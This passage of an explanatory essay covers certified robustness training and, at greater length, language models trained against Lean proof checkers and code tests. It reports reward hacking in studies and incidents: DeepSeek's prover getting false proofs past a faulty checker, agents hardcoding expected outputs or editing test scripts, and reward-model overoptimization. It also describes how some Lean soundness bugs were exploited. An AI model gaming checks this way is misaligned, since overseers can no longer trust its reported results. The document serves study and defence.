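| SABR for largest change only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| SABR for straight-line distance only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
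| CURE-Scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

Some of the uncertified images may be robust anyway, but the low figures for training on one norm show that little of the guarantee carries over to the others. CURE-Scratch recovers much of it but loses about two points each of standard accuracy and certified accuracy at 8/255. CURE-Finetune certifies slightly more images under all three norms but loses almost 12 points of standard accuracy.

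Jiang and colleagues also certified some networks against changes that the networks had not been trained on. Over three sets of changes drawn from rotation, shearing, scaling, contrast and brightness, the average certified accuracy was 28.1% for training on the largest change only, 32.9% for CURE-Scratch, and 34.9% for a simpler version that adds the two losses. The changes were mild. One set allowed only rotations of up to 10 degrees, and another allowed 2 degrees of rotation with 2% shearing.

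Patches that can change a 2 × 2 block of pixels completely were harder to certify against. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained for small radii, training on the largest change alone left no images certified. The best CURE variant, which trained each half of a batch on a different norm, certified 16.0%. On MNIST, 68.9% of images were certified without CURE and 77.4% with CURE-Scratch.

Fully certifying a text model as large as BERT is infeasible, so Jiang and colleagues tested robustness with attacks that substitute words in film reviews. CURE-Scratch kept 28.4% accuracy under one attack and 17.6% under another, compared with 16.8% and 9.4% for training on a single norm. These results don't guarantee robustness, and most altered reviews still fooled the model.

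Certified training also has mixed results on ordinary image corruptions. On the corrupted MNIST digits in *CTBENCH*, it did better than adversarial training on digits reduced to their outlines and worse on digits with a stripe across them. Changing the certified radius from 0.1 to 0.3 seldom made much difference, so a larger radius is a poor substitute for specifying the kind of change the network needs to withstand.

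### Specifying the change that matters

Some realistic changes involve so few possibilities that no verifier is needed. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) considers filters that replace each pixel with the average, median, smallest or largest value in a square around it. The square's width must be a whole number of pixels, so each filter can produce only 223 versions of an image 224 pixels wide and high. Running the network on all of them shows whether the filter can fool it on that image.

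Continuous changes require a proof, and a standard verifier can handle some of them if a small extra network generates the change. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) did this for an airborne system that looks for new wildfires in infrared images. The study used a finished network and did not train it against the verifier. The network compares two frames and scores how likely it is that a fire has appeared in the second.

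One requirement is that a brighter fire should not lower the score. Let b be the background and t the pattern of a fire. Refaeli and colleagues added a layer in front of the network that takes a single number s and outputs the image b + s·t. The property is then

f(b + s·t) ≥ f(b + t) for every s from 1 to a fixed maximum

The network still receives a full image, but the verifier has to search over only one number. It settled every such question in under five minutes.

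The formula is weaker than the requirement it is meant to express. If the score is 0.6 at s = 1, 0.9 at s = 1.5 and 0.7 at s = 2, the property can hold even though the score drops as the fire brightens from s = 1.5 to s = 2. Comparing every pair of brightness levels would rule this out, but the verifier would then have to search over two numbers.

The other requirement concerns blur. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the sensor spreads its light over a 5 × 5 block of pixels in a way that varies slightly between units. The score must stay above the alarm threshold for every position of the fire within the central pixel, every amount of blur the manufacturer allows, and every brightness in a set range. Only four numbers vary, but Refaeli and colleagues found this requirement much harder to verify.

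The manufacturer's formula for blur uses operations that verifiers don't support, so Refaeli and colleagues trained another network to imitate the formula and placed that network in front of the detector. A proof then covers the imitated blur, so the proof's value depends on how closely the imitation matches the formula.

A detector that always raised the alarm would satisfy both requirements. Refaeli and colleagues rule this out by setting the threshold from the false alarm rate measured on recorded flights. This safeguard is a test on a sample of flights, and the proofs don't replace it.

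## Does the same happen when language models are trained against proof checkers and tests?

Language models that write proofs and programs also train against automatic checkers, and in at least one case a model learned to get false proofs accepted. These models train by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely.

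Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe a typical setup. Their model writes proofs for Lean, a proof assistant that mathematicians use. In each round it makes 32 attempts at each of 256 theorems. An attempt that passes the check earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0. Training then compares each attempt with the others at the same theorem. In the standard version of this method, the strength of the push towards or away from an attempt is

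(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 16 of the 32 attempts pass, each passing attempt gets a push of 1. If only one passes, its push is about 5.6. If none pass, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that theorem. A false proof that the checker accepts therefore has the most influence on training when the model can't otherwise prove the theorem.

A neural network verifier checks the model itself, but Lean checks only individual outputs, so ten thousand accepted proofs guarantee nothing about the model's next one. The training data can also differ. The counterexample-guided loop trains on corrected failures, whereas an earlier stage of DeepSeek's training used proofs that had passed, so the model would learn to imitate any proof wrongly accepted at that stage.

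Lean's error messages are the closest equivalent to a verifier's counterexamples. *Goedel-Prover-V2* describes a model that learns to use these messages to correct its own proofs. Self-correction raised its score from 88.1% to 90.4% on MiniF2F, a benchmark of mostly competition problems. But an error message identifies a fault in a single proof, not a property that the network lacks, as a verifier's counterexample does.

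### False proofs that Lean never checked

Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense proofs, because the proof checker will reject them. His argument assumes that the proofs reach Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks every step, but some of DeepSeek's proofs didn't reach it.

Ren and colleagues trained two models, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model solved 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The smaller model solved 13 that the larger one didn't, and they presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning. They noticed that the smaller model often used Cardinal.toNat, a function that converts the size of a set into an ordinary number, while the larger model didn't.

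Lean users found the real explanation on their community's forum, in a thread that Jiang (2025) started, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*. Wang Jingting, who had been trying out the small model, pointed out that the two sample proofs in the paper's appendix hardly proved anything. Both used a command called apply?. Other users, notably Thomas Zhu, then worked out how such a proof could pass:

1. The command apply? searches Lean's library for a theorem that would finish the current step. If it finds none, it fills the gap with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.
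2. Lean normally warns the user about a "sorry". In versions up to 4.12, apply? could suppress that warning and any later error messages.
3. Cardinal.toNat left a technical detail of the proof unresolved. Lean then silently dropped the theorem without sending it to the kernel.
4. A program that looked only for error messages found none and counted the proof as correct.

DeepSeek was using Lean 4.9. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous DeepSeek prover, confirmed that its checker relied on Lean's messages and thought the new one did too.

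The fault had little effect on the main results. Forum users checked the 439 MiniF2F solutions that DeepSeek had released and found one false proof. George Tsoukalas, who helps run the Putnam benchmark, checked the large model's 49 proofs with a stricter tool, and all of them passed. Ren and colleagues later revised their paper to acknowledge that the small model had used the fault to pass several Putnam problems. They wrote that the large model's outputs didn't do this. But the false MiniF2F proof was missing from the revised release, and one of the large model's scores fell from 18 to 17, so the large model had probably used the fault at least once.

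Reinforcement learning is probably the cause, but nobody has published how often the trick appeared before and after that stage of training. Xin hadn't seen `apply?` in the previous model's proofs. However, the small model still failed on most Putnam problems, whereas a model that had fully learned the trick could have used it to "prove" almost anything.

The published scores contained a warning sign. When the models answered without reasoning first, the small one solved 23 Putnam problems, more than the large one (16) and more than it solved with reasoning (11). The neural network verifiers with faulty proofs had shown similarly implausible leads.

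### Stricter proof checking

*DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) examines which of the available checks would have caught the false proofs. Asking Lean to list the axioms that the theorem depends on would have worked, but only because Lean would have reported an error saying the theorem didn't exist. Running lean4checker, which sends stored proofs through the kernel again, would have found nothing wrong, because the false theorem was never stored.

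*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives another trick, which takes two lines of code. The first line redefines the plus sign for whole numbers as multiplication. The second states that 1 + 0 = 0, which is now true because 1 × 0 = 0. The proof is valid, but the theorem no longer means what it appears to mean.

| Check | DeepSeek's missing theorem | Redefined plus sign |
|---|---|---|
| Run Lean and look for errors | missed | missed |
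| List the axioms | caught | missed |
| lean4checker alone | missed | missed |
| Compare with a separately written statement | caught | caught |

Only the last check catches both. Volunteers had already written tools that do this, including SafeVerify, which Tsoukalas used. Rute proposed an official version, and Lean now has one, called comparator. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, someone first writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, and checks it outside the sandbox. The statement must match the trusted one exactly, including every definition it uses, and the proof may use only permitted axioms. The guide recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

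Strict checks take more computation, and one participant in Rute's discussion argued that the most thorough ones are unsuitable for use in a training loop. A lab could train with a fast check and run the strict one at the end. That would protect the published scores, but the model would still have spent part of its training learning to fool the fast check instead of learning mathematics. For this reason, another participant recommended using the safest possible check during training.

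### Faults in the kernel itself

The DeepSeek fault was in Lean's outer layers, but in July 2026 the developers fixed two bugs in the kernel within a week. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) explains that exploiting this bug required a malicious program running alongside the kernel, so it didn't affect comparator.

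The second was more serious. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced this to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The developers released a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

This bug did affect comparator. Nanoda, an independently written kernel, didn't share it, so using both would normally have caught the false proof. But Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes how Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and a different one in nanoda. Independent checkers therefore protect much less against a proof designed to fool both than against chance errors.

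Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof that relied on a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code. For a one-byte piece of text at an impossibly distant position, the logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, the two results produce a contradiction. The false proof did leave a trace, because Lean listed an extra axiom for the compiled calculation. Rounding causes the same kind of mismatch in neural network verifiers.

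People found these faults by looking for them or by examining suspicious results, so the faults aren't evidence that training exploits the kernel. They do show that AI models can help find such faults. Reading the proofs will also become a weaker safeguard as proofs get longer. A user spotted DeepSeek's false proofs by reading two examples, but Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines.

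### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

Even a perfect kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem. Tsoukalas found that two of the 49 Putnam problems credited to DeepSeek had mistakes in their formal statements that made them much easier than the originals. DeepSeek's proofs of those statements were valid, but its corrected score was 47.

Such mistakes are easy to make. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. Someone who states a theorem about every natural number n for which n − 1 < 0 may be thinking of n = 0, but in Lean no natural number meets that condition. The theorem is then vacuously true, and a model can prove any conclusion from the assumption, including 1 = 2.

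Training rewards this proof as much as a proof of a hard theorem. The reward can't simply exclude looking for contradictory assumptions, because this is a legitimate method that proofs by contradiction rely on. The revised DeepSeek paper gives an example of the model exploiting contradictory assumptions in a combinatorics benchmark.

Mistakes can also make a theorem false, and then even a perfect model earns no reward. Rute recommends using a strong prover to search for both kinds of mistake by trying to disprove each statement and to derive a contradiction from its assumptions. This would catch the example above, but not a true statement that is easier to prove than intended. *ProofGate*, an audit of published Lean proofs, therefore checks separately whether the proof is valid, whether the statement matches the intended problem, and whether it is vacuous.

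The same limits apply to software. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found. Earlier work of this kind took far longer. The seL4 operating system kernel alone required 20 person-years.

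One of the new proofs covers a library for RISC-V chips. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is much stronger than passing tests because it covers every such input. But the library could still return a wrong answer, or fail on a larger input or in a program with several threads. To prove more, someone would have to write down further requirements, and deciding what a library should do is often harder than stating that it mustn't crash.

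### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Most training on code uses tests instead of proofs. Like an attack on an image classifier, a test suite can find failures but can't rule them out. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the tests are [1, 2, 3] and [4, 9]. A program that returns the last number passes both. A held-out test, which the model hasn't seen, would expose the error if it used a list such as [5, 2].

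A program that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones might come from an honest mistake, so *Countdown-Code* (2026) doesn't treat that result alone as proof of cheating. In the paper's coding experiment, a second model checks each program for answers copied from the tests. The cheating rate is the number of confirmed cheats divided by the number of programs that pass the visible tests. If 60 of 100 programs pass and the second model flags 12 of those 60, the rate is 20%.

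*EvilGenie* (2025) uses both methods. It gives coding agents a problem, a file of tests and a script that runs them. It also holds back 30% of the tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. An agent can cheat by writing the expected answers into its program, by reading them from the file or by editing the script. A model acting as judge was good at recognising clear cases of cheating, and the held-out tests added little. One likely reason is that the held-out tests are a random sample from the same suite, so a program that is wrong only in unusual cases can pass them too.

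*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating without a judge by changing the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions must fail, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. On one set of software repair tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing. The 76% shows how often the model cheats to satisfy a visible test when no honest solution can pass, but it doesn't estimate cheating on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution can.

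In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on a set of research engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. On the research engineering tasks, the model could see the code that calculated its score. METR thinks this is probably why the rates differed, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

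Some cases are harder to classify. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent repairing a date library that converts days into weeks and months. The agent added a condition to its program based on the conversion settings used in the visible tests. The condition might be right for all users, or only for the tests.

### Do more tests help?

Additional tests catch more wrong programs. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) generated extra tests for SWE-bench, a widely used set of software repair tasks, and found 345 submitted repairs that the original tests had wrongly accepted.

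The effect of better tests on training is less clear. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote better tests for a large collection of programming competition problems in *CodeContests+* and got better results from reinforcement learning. But the new tests improved on the old ones mainly by accepting more correct programs. Part of the gain may therefore come from rewarding correct solutions that the old tests had rejected, and the result doesn't show that models cheated less.

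Adding held-out tests to training also makes a high pass rate on them weaker evidence of correctness, just as resisting the attack used in training is weak evidence of robustness. Measuring progress then requires new tests, preferably from a different source.

Developers can also penalise particular kinds of cheating. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, lists signs of it, including weakening an existing test, obtaining the hidden tests from a later version of the project, and adding code that suppresses a reported error without fixing its cause. The paper treats weakening a graded test as ineffective, presumably because the grader uses its own copy. Protecting the tests this way is safer than detecting changes to them, since it doesn't depend on recognising every form of cheating.

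### Learned graders

Some tasks, such as writing a summary, can't be checked with a proof or a test. For these, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its score as the reward. The reward model is the least reliable of these checkers, because its scores aren't guaranteed to be accurate for answers unlike those it was trained on.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training optimises a language model too heavily against such a score. Paying people to grade every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and tracked the scores from both. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large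 model's score rose at first and then fell.

They also tried a simpler method, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, the true score followed the curve

true score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Beyond that point, more selection makes the answers worse. Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, delayed the decline.

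The true score in this experiment came from another model, but earlier work found the same pattern with people as judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to write summaries that a reward model would score highly. People liked the summaries more at first, but with stronger optimisation they liked them less, even as the reward model's scores kept rising. Training against a monitor, a model that checks for misconduct, carries a similar risk because the trained model may learn to hide its misconduct.

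### How far does the comparison with certified training hold?

Reinforcement learning seems more likely than certified training to find a checker's bugs. Certified training follows a gradient that doesn't reflect rounding errors or bugs outside the bound's formula. Reinforcement learning needs no gradient through the checker. It tries many outputs and reinforces whatever passes, so it can exploit any fault that one of those outputs triggers.

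Such accidents needn't be common to affect training. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 triggers a fault. A round of 8,192 attempts, as in DeepSeek's training, then has about an 8% chance of triggering it at least once, and over 100 rounds the chance is above 99.9%. After the first success, the model becomes more likely to exploit the fault again. This may help explain why the DeepSeek case has no known equivalent in certified training.

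Proof checking mostly avoids the loss of accuracy that loose bounds cause in certified training. Lean does reject some sound arguments, usually because the model has left out a step or used the wrong form, but fixing these problems doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

Proof checking also has an advantage after training. Users can check every proof the model writes and discard the failures, so they don't have to trust the model. A neural network that controls a machine needs a guarantee before it is used, because it may have no safe way to discard an action and try again. Tests and learned graders can also screen each output after training, but if the model learned to exploit their blind spots, they will still miss those faults.
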